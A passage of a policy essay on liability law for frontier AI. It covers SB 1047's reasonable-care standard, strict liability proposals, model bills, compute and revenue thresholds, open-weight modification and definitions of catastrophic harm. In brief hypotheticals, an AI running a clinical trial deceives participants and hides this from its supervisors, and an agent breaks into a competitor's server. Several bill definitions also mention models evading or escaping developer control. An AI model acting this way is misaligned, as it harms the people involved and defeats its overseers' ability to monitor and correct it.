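Hand put no numbers into the formula either. He held that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, given the short January days and the busy wartime harbour. He also counted non-financial burdens, since the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". A frontier developer could similarly argue that a filter that stops a would-be poisoner also imposes a burden by turning away toxicologists. A statute should make clear whether the burden includes such lost benefits.

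### SB 1047's conduct clause

The most detailed attempt to write reasonable care into a frontier statute is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which the governor vetoed. An early version let a developer escape some duties if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability. A marked-up draft replaced that phrase with "provide reasonable assurance", and the August 2024 amendments changed "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" throughout.

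The last change altered the developer's obligation, because assurance depends on how confident the developer can be about the model, whereas care depends on what the developer does. A company that runs every test experts recommend and gets ambiguous results has probably taken reasonable care in testing, but it may be unable to give reasonable assurance.

Calvin explained the amendment by saying that models can behave unexpectedly and a developer cannot foresee every harm. Critics had gone further, saying that the old test demanded proof of safety, which a group of Caltech researchers called "virtually impossible". Brookings argued in *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) that this was a misreading, because the text expressly stated that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty. Brookings expected the new wording to make safety less rigorous and the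 law more certain. That seems right for the clauses that the amendment changed.

The final bill applied the new standard at several stages. Before training a model, the developer had to write a safety and security protocol. The protocol's measures, if they worked, had to be enough to satisfy the developer's duty to "take reasonable care to avoid producing" a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the bill's term for catastrophic harm. In its testing procedure, the developer had to take reasonable care to find out whether the model, or a modified version of it, posed such a risk. Before release, it had to take reasonable care to install appropriate safeguards and to make the model's actions traceable to the model. A catch-all clause required reasonable care in taking any other appropriate measures.

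The supposedly softer standard of August 2024 still limited the risk itself, in a separate clause that did not mention care. The clause forbade a developer to release a model, or to use it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. A company that had installed every known safeguard would still have to withhold its model if it found that the model gave real help to someone building a biological weapon.

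That limit was vague because the bill did not define an unreasonable risk, and the supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains it circularly, as a risk that a reasonable person would not find reasonable. The clause also left unclear whether a developer would break the law by releasing a model whose danger it could not have discovered. Read literally, the clause banned such a release, because it applied whenever "there is" an unreasonable risk. Anyone reusing the clause should either add that the developer knew or should have known of the risk, or state that the ban applies regardless of what the developer knew or could have known.

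To guide courts on reasonable care, the August amendments added four considerations, all of them "relevant but not conclusive":

- the quality of the developer's safety and security protocol;
- how faithfully the developer followed it;
- whether the protocol, on paper and in practice, was inferior, comparable or superior to those of companies with comparably powerful models;
- how rigorously the developer investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks.

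Since none of these factors was conclusive, a company could not defend itself just by showing that it had followed its own protocol. Following a weak protocol would count for it on one factor and against it on another. All four factors concerned the developer's procedures, and none covered the cost of an omitted safeguard, the size or likelihood of the harm, or the benefits of the model. Weighing these considerations is the core of the Hand formula, but a judge would have had to read that weighing into the word "reasonable". The factors also did not formally apply to the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, because they governed only whether the developer had exercised reasonable care.

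The bill's supporters argue in their summary that it was clearer than existing tort law. It was clearer about whether a duty existed and what evidence would matter, but it gave developers little more guidance than an ordinary negligence case would on how much testing is enough.

### Why industry custom gives little guidance

Under the third factor, courts would have considered what other developers do. Hand also wrote the classic opinion on how much weight such custom carries, the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the tugboat case that Kierans and colleagues cite.

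In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. A gale off New Jersey sank two of the barges. The weather bureau had broadcast forecasts of rising winds that morning and evening, and four other tows on the same coast had already sheltered behind the Delaware Breakwater. The two tugs kept going because the only radios on board belonged to crew members and did not work. The master of the *Montrose* testified that he would have sought shelter if he had received a report like the evening one.

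The tugs' owner pointed out that few operators supplied radios. Only one company did so as a rule. Hand answered that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, and that courts must in the end decide what the law requires.

The court did not need that broad statement to reach its decision, though lawyers usually cite the case for it. It found no custom of carrying radios, because "some had them, some did not", so it could side with the operators who had thought them necessary. Washington State's highest court went further in 1974. It held eye doctors negligent for not testing a patient under 40 for glaucoma, although their profession did not require the test at that age.

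The narrower reasoning fits frontier AI well, because a single careful company can raise the standard for all of them. If one of five leading developers screens every request about dangerous pathogens, its practice shows that screening is possible and affordable, and a court can ask the other four why they don't do it.

Agreement among the five is much weaker evidence. When hundreds of firms in a long-established trade all omit a precaution, many people have probably considered and rejected it. Five companies racing one another may have omitted it because none wanted to fall a month behind. They also keep much of their practice secret, and their models differ enough that a safeguard one company omits may matter only for another's model. In aviation software, by contrast, the DO-178C standard requires documentation throughout a program's life, so investigators can compare a manufacturer's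 work with established requirements.

Voluntary standards could fill part of the gap. SB 1047 required developers to "consider" industry best practices and guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), though not to follow them. Kierans and colleagues point to NIST guidance suggesting that developers make a plan for halting a system that poses unacceptable risk. Citing a 2024 review, they report that many frontier labs did not appear to have such a plan, and conclude that many companies are already breaching a duty of care.

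NIST presents its framework as voluntary and tells users to adapt it to their needs, so a court could treat a missing plan as evidence of carelessness but would not have to find the developer careless. A plaintiff would also have to show that a plan would have prevented the harm. A drafter could still make the standard firmer, without inventing new rules, by directing courts to give particular weight to named guidance.

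### Strict liability as an alternative

Strict liability avoids these arguments about care, because no court has to decide whether a safeguard was worth its price. The developer can make that calculation privately. In the example of the $40 million safeguard and the $5 billion harm, negligence law does not require the safeguard, so a 1% yearly risk remains and potential victims bear an expected loss of $50 million a year. Under strict liability, the developer bears that loss. It still won't buy the safeguard, because $40 million plus the remaining $20 million of expected harm is more than $50 million. But it now has to treat $50 million a year as a cost of running the model, which gives it reason to withdraw the model if it earns less than that.

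In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability because negligence courts examine how carefully people carry out an activity but rarely whether they should have undertaken it. When a driver hits someone, Weil notes, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but never whether the trip was worth the danger or the car needed to be so large. Similarly, a court would look at a developer's tests and filters but probably not at its decision to release a powerful model that nobody fully understands. Tort law already applies strict liability to activities that remain dangerous however careful people are, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, and Weil would add frontier AI development to them.

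Weil's other main argument is that under a negligence rule, a developer that adopts every well-established precaution has no legal reason to look for better ones. Anthropic wrote during the SB 1047 debate that in AI safety "best practices are the subject of original scientific research". If the known methods are inadequate, a duty to use them will be inadequate too, whereas a company that has to pay for every accident gains from discovering better methods. This is the strongest part of Weil's case. A well-drafted duty of care can narrow this gap, for instance by treating a failure to investigate a known danger as a breach, but it can't easily require developers to discover better precautions.

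#### Damages for catastrophes that didn't happen

Compensation cannot deter harms so large that nobody could pay for them. A company that would go bankrupt paying $50 billion has no financial reason to care whether it causes $50 billion of harm or $5 trillion. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* assumes that most of the expected harm from AI comes from harms too large to compensate.

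One proposal is to make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe when a smaller accident exposes it. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial, deceives people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, who each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. Divided among the participants, that gives each of them $20 million in punitive damages, which are damages beyond compensation, on top of the $100,000.

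Current doctrine is an obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and courts are reluctant to award a high multiple of the compensation. Here the multiple is 200. Weil thinks state courts could change these rules and legislators could do so sooner. The jury would also have to come up with the 0.2% figure, which is at least as hard as estimating the terms of the Hand formula. Weil concedes the difficulty but argues that any policy for reducing AI risk depends on a similar estimate, and that a jury looking back at a failed system knows more than a regulator looking ahead. Both points are fair, but a regulator can revise a rule that was based on a poor estimate, whereas the jury's estimate would lead directly to a $2 billion judgment.

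Another difficulty is that the $2 billion award covers the full risk only if every deployment that dangerous leads to a smaller accident and a successful lawsuit. If only one in ten does, the developer expects to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. Courts could multiply the award by ten, but then the developer may be unable to pay it. Weil accepts that the scheme depends on how often these smaller accidents, or "warning shots", occur. If a developer and its insurers can pay at most $10 billion per case, punitive damages could account for a catastrophe costing up to $10 trillion when there are 1,000 warning shots for every catastrophe, but only $100 billion when there are ten.

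Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits while leaving the catastrophic risk untouched. A commenter on *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* suggests tying the award to how closely the two risks are correlated, which would reduce the problem but give the jury another quantity to estimate. Weil also wants legislators to require liability insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, so that an insurer would have to judge the risk before release. A talk by Weil in February 2026 was to cover the same combination of strict liability, insurance and punitive damages (Harvard College, 2026). The insurance requirement looks like the more practical half of the plan because it would take effect before any accident.

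#### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, wrote the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* in July 2026 for state legislatures to adopt. The act would declare developing, training and releasing frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity and make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm that their models cause. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted autonomously or contrary to its design. If several frontier developers had contributed to the model, a victim could recover the full damages from any one of them, and that company could then seek shares from the others. Businesses that only use or resell the model would be exempt from the new liability.

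The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) gives the main practical reason, which is that victims cannot prove carelessness when the company withholds the evidence about design and training. Legislators have a milder remedy for this real obstacle. Under the European Union's abandoned AI Liability Directive, a court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system and, if the company refused, presumed that it had breached its duty of care unless it proved otherwise. Liability would still depend on whether the company had taken care, but the company would benefit much less from secrecy.

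For open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify, the bill would limit liability to "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm within five years of release. Courts would therefore have to decide what the developer should have expected, which the rest of the bill mostly does not require.

The bill adopts Weil's standard but omits the parts meant for uninsurable harm, which are an insurance requirement and punitive damages for near misses. A developer would therefore face the new liability only after a catastrophe, when it might have too little money to pay. The bill also lets the attorney general seek a penalty for each "violation", although its central section assigns liability and contains no rule of conduct. A state that wanted to control developers' conduct would need to add a duty of care, which would be compatible with the bill because it preserves negligence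 claims.

#### Could strict liability deter too much?

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, whose article Weil was answering, worry that strict liability would hold back innovation, partly because AI benefits people who never pay for it. Suppose a model is worth $2 billion to its developer and customers and $3 billion to everyone else, through scientific results that anyone can use, and its expected harm is $2.5 billion. Releasing it would bring society a net gain of $2.5 billion, but a developer that had to pay for all of the harm and earned none of the outside benefit would lose money and so would not release it.

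Weil replies that governments should reward such benefits directly, with grants, tax credits or prizes, instead of letting developers leave victims uncompensated. A subsidy can target a beneficial medical model, while an exemption from liability helps every model, including useless and dangerous ones. This is persuasive as policy design, but the legislature that imposes liability may not be the one that pays subsidies. A state that passed the Future of Life Institute's bill would have no control over federal research money, and its developers would face liability immediately.

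For accidents whose damages a developer can afford to pay, strict liability might well discourage some releases that would have done more good than harm. For the largest catastrophes, however, bankruptcy limits what the developer can lose, so liability may deter too little. A duty of care enforced only through damages has the same weakness.

### Is reasonable care too vague?

Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, objected that SB 1047 would "rely on standards that do not exist", in a letter to legislators quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory. His objection was stronger when he made it, because the bill required reasonable assurance, rather than reasonable care, until the August amendments. Brookings points out that reasonable care has hundreds of years of precedent. California's Civil Code already makes people responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary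 care", and businesses from hospitals to shipping lines operate under similarly open-ended rules.

The objection therefore fails as a claim that courts cannot apply the standard, but it is stronger as a complaint that developers cannot plan around it. In *Carroll Towing*, Hand reviewed more than a dozen decisions on absent barge attendants, going back to 1843, and concluded that they yielded no general rule. Owners could still learn from those decisions, for example, that leaving a barge unattended despite storm warnings was risky. Precedent of this kind builds up because accidents are frequent. Nobody wants to learn what reasonable care means for frontier models from a dozen catastrophes, and smaller incidents will produce precedent slowly if companies settle.

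A statute can supply some of the missing guidance by directing an agency to publish examples of adequate and inadequate precautions and revise them every year. It could then let a court presume that a developer who followed the current version took reasonable care. The presumption should be rebuttable. Otherwise a developer could escape liability by following official advice that it knew had missed a serious danger, much as the tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper* tried to escape liability by pointing to industry custom.

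## Deciding which developers and models are covered

The AI LEAD Act applies to companies of every size because it deals with ordinary injuries. Frontier bills try to cover only the few models that could do catastrophic harm, since a start-up whose model sorts invoices does not need a programme to prevent biological attacks. Nobody can measure how dangerous a model will be before it is trained, so drafters rely on a proxy that is easier to measure.

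Coverage can depend on the computing power used to train a model, the cost of that computing, the developer's revenue or spending, the model's capabilities, or an official's decision to designate it. Most proposals combine two or more of these criteria.

| Text | Test for the model | Test for the company |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | More than 10²⁶ operations, costing more than $100 million | None |
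| SB 53, RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 (enacted) | More than 10²⁶ operations | "Large" above $500 million in annual revenue |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | More than 10²⁶ operations | "Large" above $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years; "very large" above $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
| Michigan HB 4668 (pending in mid-2026) | More than $5 million in computing | More than $100 million in computing over 12 months |
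| EU AI Act (in force) | 10²³ operations for basic obligations; 10²⁵ or designation for the heaviest | None |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the three state laws use revenue only to identify "large" developers. A smaller company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations does not have to publish a safety framework, but it still has to publish a report on each new model and tell officials about serious incidents.

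### Training compute

An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, and 10²⁶ is a one followed by 26 zeros. The figure comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which CSIS says is still the reference point for most state bills.

A compute threshold has a major advantage: a developer can calculate the number of operations before training starts, so it knows that it owes the duty while it can still plan its tests and secure its computers. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations also leaves out nearly all developers. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that three models had passed it (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and that about fifteen more lay between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ would therefore have caught about six times as many. The count is probably higher now, but developers seldom publish their training compute, so outsiders have to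 estimate it.

Compute is a poor guide to danger when a model gets its abilities in some other way, such as distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Because the new model learns from finished answers, it can come close to the stronger one with a fraction of the computing. The FRONTIER Act's definition counts the original training run and any later training the developer adds, but not the computing that went into the stronger model.

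New York's legislators tried to close this gap in an earlier version of the RAISE Act, which covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in computing. They probably had in mind DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 at a reported cost of $6 million. CSIS, which describes R1 as a distilled model, suggests that the legislators dropped the clause because it would have missed small, powerful models made with other techniques. That criticism is fair, but without the clause, a cheap distilled model falls outside all three state frontier laws.

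A compute threshold can also become outdated in two opposite ways. If training methods became twice as efficient every year, then after three years a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation model with 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations, far below the threshold. Meanwhile, as computing got cheaper, companies well behind the leaders would cross 10²⁶ with models that no longer raised concern. Legislators would need to lower the threshold to fix the first problem and raise it to fix the second.

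The FRONTIER Act allows only the second correction. Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a Commerce Department official must set the thresholds where they best capture the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, and review them at least every two years, but may only increase them. If a 10²⁵ model turned out to be dangerous, the official could describe the problem in the review but would need Congress to fix it. A drafter can avoid this by writing "adjust" instead of "increase".

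### Training cost and company size

SB 1047 added a $100 million training-cost threshold to its compute threshold, which would have protected universities and small companies from a duty they could not afford to meet. The developer would have calculated the cost from average cloud computing prices at the start of training.

As computing gets cheaper, a fixed cost threshold exempts larger and larger models. If 10²⁵ operations cost $10 million, a model reaches a $100 million threshold at 10²⁶ operations. If the price falls to $3 million, a developer can use 3.3 × 10²⁶ operations before the law applies. Governor Newsom objected in his veto message that the bill overlooked smaller models that might be just as dangerous, and the cost test would have made that problem worse every year.

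Michigan's bill instead sets a low spending threshold for the individual model and a high one for the developer's total computing over a year. A $6 million model would be covered if its developer had spent another $95 million that year on experiments and earlier models. This works better for distillation, where the final training run can be the cheapest part of the work. It still would not cover a small company that distils one dangerous model and does little else.

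A developer's revenue is an even poorer guide to what its models can do. Revenue shows which companies can afford lawyers and auditors, so it is a sensible basis for deciding how much paperwork a company must do. But using it to decide who owes a duty of care would leave out well-funded laboratories that have nothing to sell yet. Such a laboratory may be training and using a very capable model internally, where no customer would notice a problem.

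Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) calls the bill's framework "risk-based", but its tiers depend on a company's revenue and spending. A company must pass both tests to count as large, so a laboratory that has spent $2 billion and earned nothing would not. It would count if the bill required only one of the two. The earlier Great American AI Act was even looser, because a company with revenue of $50 million or less did not count as a frontier developer at all. The FRONTIER Act does combine the figures for a company and its affiliates, which makes it harder to avoid the tiers by moving a model into a small subsidiary.

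A new training method can make a compute threshold outdated, but not a threshold based on company size, because it doesn't change what a firm earns. Inflation gradually lowers the real value of a company-size threshold, but a clause requiring annual adjustment solves that.

### Capability and designation

A test of what a model can do comes closest to the danger that legislators care about. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, defines a frontier model as one that can perform tasks in at least two areas of human thought, such as language and planning, and is capable of causing death, substantial injury, severe psychological harm or significant disruption of critical infrastructure if it operates without meaningful human control. Anyone who develops, maintains or controls such a model is a frontier developer, however little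 computing it took. A developer also qualifies by training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, a figure the bill puts in brackets so that each state can choose its own.

The definition would cover a dangerous distilled model and would not become obsolete as training methods change. But it would also cover almost any chatbot that can hold a long, persuasive conversation, because such a chatbot could do severe psychological harm to somebody. A ten-person company that built its own small companion model would therefore be a frontier developer. This breadth is not a serious problem in a product-liability bill, which exists to compensate individual injuries, but a bill aimed at catastrophes would need a much higher level of harm in the definition.

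The harder problem with using capability as the criterion is timing, because a developer finds out what a model can do by testing it after some or all of the training, and users often discover abilities that the tests missed. This matters less in a lawsuit, where the injury is itself evidence of what the model could do. But several of SB 1047's obligations began before training, and a company can't comply with those if it learns only afterwards that they applied. For such duties, compute works better as the main criterion, with capability as a second one to cover models that turn out to be more dangerous than their size suggests.

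The EU's AI Office can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk, which triggers the heaviest obligations. Designation can cover an unusual model without a new definition, and the developer knows it is covered once it has been told. However, officials must first find the model, and they are least likely to know about one that a company uses only internally. A developer might also argue that it owed no duty before it was notified, even if it already knew how dangerous the model was.

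A draft of California's SB 53 would have had the attorney general report to the legislature on dangerous developers outside the bill's definition, but only a new statute could have added them. CSIS notes that this would have been slower but more democratic than the EU's procedure. A procedure that takes a year is nearly useless for a model whose weights are about to be released online.

### Which companies fall in or out

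Four invented companies show how the tests differ. Each pays $3 million for every 10²⁵ operations.

- An established lab trains a model with 10²⁷ operations for $300 million. It earns $10 billion a year and has spent $20 billion on AI in three years.
- A lab with no sales trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations for $150 million. It has spent $2 billion.
- A distiller copies the abilities of a leading model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations for $6 million. It earns $1 billion a year from other software.
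- A modifier downloads another company's covered model and trains it further with 4 × 10²⁵ operations for $12 million. It earns $30 million a year.

| Company | SB 1047 | Three state laws | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established lab | Covered | Covered as large | Covered as very large |
| Lab with no sales | Covered | Covered, with lighter obligations | Covered, but not as large |
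| Distiller | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Modifier | Covered | Uncertain; lighter obligations at most | Uncertain; not large |

The distiller is the most worrying omission, since its model may be nearly as capable as the established lab's. The EU's threshold and the abandoned clause in the RAISE Act would both cover the distiller. Michigan's bill would cover it if the company had spent enough on other computing that year.

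It is unclear whether someone who modifies an existing model counts as a frontier developer under the FRONTIER Act. The Act's count of operations includes "the original training run" as well as later fine-tuning, which means further training on a narrower set of material. Under one reading, anyone who fine-tunes a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations becomes a frontier developer, however little computing they add. Under another, only the computing that the modifier supplied counts. SB 53 has similar wording. The consequences are limited because the heavier obligations fall on large developers, but a general duty of care that used the same definition could apply even to a graduate student who fine-tunes such a model.

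### Models that somebody else has modified

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can create a derivative model by training the original further, combining it with other software or removing its safeguards. If the original developer's duty ended at the first change, a careless company could escape it by having a partner make a trivial change. If the duty never ended, the company would be responsible for the actions of people who had spent millions of dollars turning its model into something else.

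SB 1047 set a second, lower threshold for fine-tuning. A company that fine-tuned a covered model became the developer of a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million on that computing. CSIS gives the compute threshold as 10²⁵ operations, but the bill that the legislature passed set it at 3 × 10²⁵.

Suppose a software company further trained a covered model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is below the threshold, so the new version would be a derivative and the original developer would remain responsible for it. The original developer would not automatically be liable for whatever the software company did, but its duty of reasonable care extended to derivatives, so it might have to check whether modest fine-tuning brought out a dangerous ability.

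A company that used 4 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of $12 million, to modify another developer's model would meet both thresholds. It would then count as a developer and have to write a safety protocol and run tests before release. The original developer would still owe its duty for the model it had released, but the company that modified it would be responsible for the new version.

The rule is easy to apply, and both companies can work out the answer in advance. Its weakness is that it measures effort rather than added risk. Removing a model's safeguards takes very little computing, while teaching it tax law might take a lot. If the tax company used 4 × 10²⁵ operations, it would become responsible for the new version's ability to help with weapons, although that ability came entirely from the original. As prices change, a run can also meet the computing threshold without meeting the cost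 threshold. At $3 million for every 10²⁵ operations, a run of exactly 3 × 10²⁵ costs $9 million, which is too little to make the company a new developer.

Anyone who adopts the rule should therefore state who is responsible when a run meets one test but not the other, and whether operations from successive runs are counted together. Otherwise, three companies could each add 2 × 10²⁵ operations and produce a very different model without any of them crossing the threshold.

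### The dispute over open weights

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block a customer or withdraw the model. Once it has published the weights, it cannot do any of this for copies that other people run. Supporters of open-weight models therefore object that holding developers responsible for modified versions would expose them to risks they cannot control, and that their safest course would be not to publish weights at all.

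The politics of open-weight models were already heated in July 2026, when Nvidia organised an open letter opposing a possible Trump administration ban or limits on them. OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, and Anthropic, which has released no open-weight models, did not sign. On the technology site Techdirt, Masnick (2026) accused Anthropic of opposing a ban while wanting to prohibit everything that makes such models good. The dispute concerned direct restrictions, but heavy liability could have a similar effect if it made releasing weights too risky for any company.

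In December 2026, people complained online that the SAFE AI Act draft would hold labs responsible for versions of their models that others had later modified. Hashim and colleagues describe the draft's liability for models' unintended actions but do not mention modified versions. Whether the complaint is correct depends on whether a modified copy still counts as the original developer's model.

If it does, the complaint has some force. A lab might publish a model's weights, and a stranger might then train the model to win customers for an online shop by any available means. If the shop's agent then broke into a competitor's server, the lab would have to pay for the damage under strict liability, even though it had no part in the training that caused the break-in and could not have switched the agent off.

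The reply is that publishing the weights was itself a choice with foreseeable consequences. The lab knew that strangers could remove the safeguards and that it could never recall the copies. It could also have removed the safeguards itself before release and tested what the model would do. The Future of Life Institute proposes that courts consider whether a developer did this kind of testing when deciding whether its model was defective. The FRONTIER Act's July text reflects a similar view of release, since it lists publishing weights as an example of a "substantial modification" that can call for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, even if the model itself is unchanged.

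This reply is convincing when applied to a duty of care. A reasonable developer would weigh the public benefit of open weights against the added danger, which may be small if equally capable weights are already available. A lab that thoroughly tested a version with the safeguards removed, found that it gave no serious help with weapons and then released the model would probably have met the duty, even if somebody later trained the model to do harm in a way nobody expected. The reply doesn't justify holding the same lab strictly liable for every later version, because a lab can foresee that strangers will modify its model without foreseeing what each of them will do.

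### "Substantial alteration" as a dividing line

The Future of Life Institute's product-liability bill declares frontier models to be products and their developers to be manufacturers. In any state that adopted it, the bill would end the disagreement among courts over whether software is a product. A developer stops being the manufacturer only if someone else made a "substantial alteration" to the model. The change must have materially affected the model's capabilities, behaviour or risks in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen at release or at its last update, and it must have been the proximate cause of the harm. The developer has to prove both points. If it does, the person responsible for the change becomes the manufacturer for that harm.

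Under the bill, substantial alterations do not include routine fine-tuning or any change that the developer "knew or should have known the release would enable". The amount of computing used is irrelevant, so the result often differs from that under SB 1047.

| Change to an open-weight covered model | Responsible under SB 1047 | Responsible under the product-liability bill |
|---|---|---|
| A hobbyist strips the safeguards with 10²⁰ operations | Original developer | Original developer, because the change was foreseeable |
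| A company teaches it tax law with 4 × 10²⁵ operations, for $12 million | The company, for the new version | Original developer, perhaps alongside the company |
| A laboratory uses secret data and 10²³ operations to give it an unforeseeable skill in designing toxins | Original developer | The laboratory, if the original developer proves its case |

The product-liability bill handles the last two cases better, because liability under it depends on where the dangerous ability came from. It would also make unenforceable the contract clauses that, according to its findings, frontier developers often use to make their business customers bear the cost of claims. Like the institute's bill on catastrophic harm, it would let a victim recover the full amount from any one of the responsible companies, which under this bill include those that distribute or use the model.

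The drawback is that the companies might not know who the manufacturer was until after a trial, whereas under SB 1047 they could calculate the answer. The outcome would depend largely on how generally a court defined what was foreseeable. Every developer that publishes weights knows in a general way that people can train them to do almost anything. If that knowledge were enough to make a change foreseeable, no change to an open-weight model would be a substantial alteration. If the developer had to foresee the particular skill that the laboratory added, the exception would apply fairly often. The drafter should choose between these readings, perhaps by asking whether a competent developer would have tested for that type of change.

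Another clause makes the problem worse for open-weight developers. If more than one frontier developer contributed to a model, the clause makes each one a manufacturer, including the developer of the base model and any developer whose published weights enabled the harmful deployment. The bill does not explain how this clause fits with the exception for substantial alterations. The exception presumably prevails, since it would otherwise give little protection to the developers most likely to need it, but the text should make that explicit.

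The bill would also apply to any harm that occurs after it takes effect, however old the model. A company that published weights in 2024 could not withdraw them or redo its pre-release testing. A statutory duty of care should apply only to release decisions made after the law takes effect, and leave earlier ones to ordinary negligence law.

For future releases, the two approaches can be combined. A statute could use a threshold like SB 1047's to identify modifiers with enough money and computing power to owe their own duty. The original developer could keep a duty to take reasonable care against modifications it should have foreseen. Negligence law already allows two careless parties to be responsible for the same injury, so a statute can hold one company responsible without releasing the other.

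## Deciding which harms count

A statute must also specify which harms developers have to guard against. SB 1047 required care only against catastrophic harm, whereas the AI LEAD Act would cover injuries and losses of any size. Suppose a company releases a poorly tested AI agent that could black out a city or empty one pensioner's bank account. A duty limited to catastrophes would require the company to take precautions only against the blackout, leaving the pensioner to rely on the common law, while a duty covering all foreseeable harm would require precautions against both.

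### Where the bills set the floor

Frontier AI bills define catastrophic harm, or "critical harm", as harm that exceeds a threshold of casualties or dollar damage and is caused in one of the ways they list.

| Text | People | Money | Listed causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon (casualties only); cyberattack on critical infrastructure; crime by a model with limited human oversight; other grave harm of comparable severity |
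| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | One of the same four types of weapon; crime by a model with no meaningful human intervention |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Expert-level help with such a weapon; cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model with no meaningful human oversight; a model evading control |
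| Illinois SB 3444 (proposed) | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | Such a weapon; crime by a model with no meaningful human intervention |
| Anthropic's draft (October 2026) | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Biological weapon; cyberattack; a model escaping its developer's control |

These definitions serve different purposes. SB 1047 used its definition to set the limits of a duty of reasonable care. The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amended law, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, dropped the ban and uses its definition mainly to determine what developers must assess and report. SB 3444, the Illinois General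 Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, uses its definition in a shield against liability. Anthropic's draft uses one to determine when the government may block a model. A floor copied from one of these texts into a duty of care may therefore not suit its new purpose.

The numbers look like the product of negotiation. CSIS notes that the casualty floor fell from 100 to 50 in the final text of SB 53, and that New York and Illinois SB 315 followed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes the new floor as more than 50 deaths, but the law counts serious injuries equally, so an attack that badly burned 51 people and killed nobody would exceed it. The text of SB 53 in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, does not define a serious injury (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law also does not add casualties and property damage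 together, so an attack that killed 45 people and destroyed $900 million of property would fall below both floors, though most people would call it a catastrophe.

The causes of harm that a law lists can matter more than its harm thresholds. Suppose a criminal uses a model to plan every step of an attack on a power grid, approves each step personally and causes $3 billion of damage. SB 53 probably wouldn't cover this attack, because it lists cyberattacks only where the model acts without meaningful human oversight. SB 1047 would have covered it, because its cyberattack clause included a model "providing precise instructions". SB 1047's wording is therefore better for a duty aimed at misuse.

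SB 1047 was looser in other respects. An attorney general could have argued that ten deaths were "mass casualties", while a developer could have argued that the term meant at least a thousand. The clause on other grave harms would have let a court add causes of harm that the legislature had not foreseen. Such a clause protects the public against unexpected dangers but leaves developers unsure what to test for.

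Anthropic's draft has the narrowest test. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government could block a model only if the risk were imminent as well as foreseeable. A company spokesperson said that the bill represented the proposals in the company's June policy framework, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. But that framework (Anthropic, 2026) defines catastrophic risk as "foreseeable and material" and does not mention imminence. The difference is large for biological weapons, because a model might give a terrorist group decisive help today with an attack that takes a year to prepare, and a developer could argue that the risk was not yet imminent. A duty of care has to apply well before an attack is imminent, so its drafter should leave out the imminence requirement.

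### What "single incident" and "materially contribute" exclude

Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, the casualties or damage must arise from a single incident. Suppose an unsupervised AI agent defrauds 200,000 people of $10,000 each. The losses total $2 billion, and theft by false pretences is a listed cause, but a court would probably treat each fraud as a separate incident. Sixty suicides linked to the same chatbot over two years would also be sixty incidents, even if one design decision contributed to all of them.

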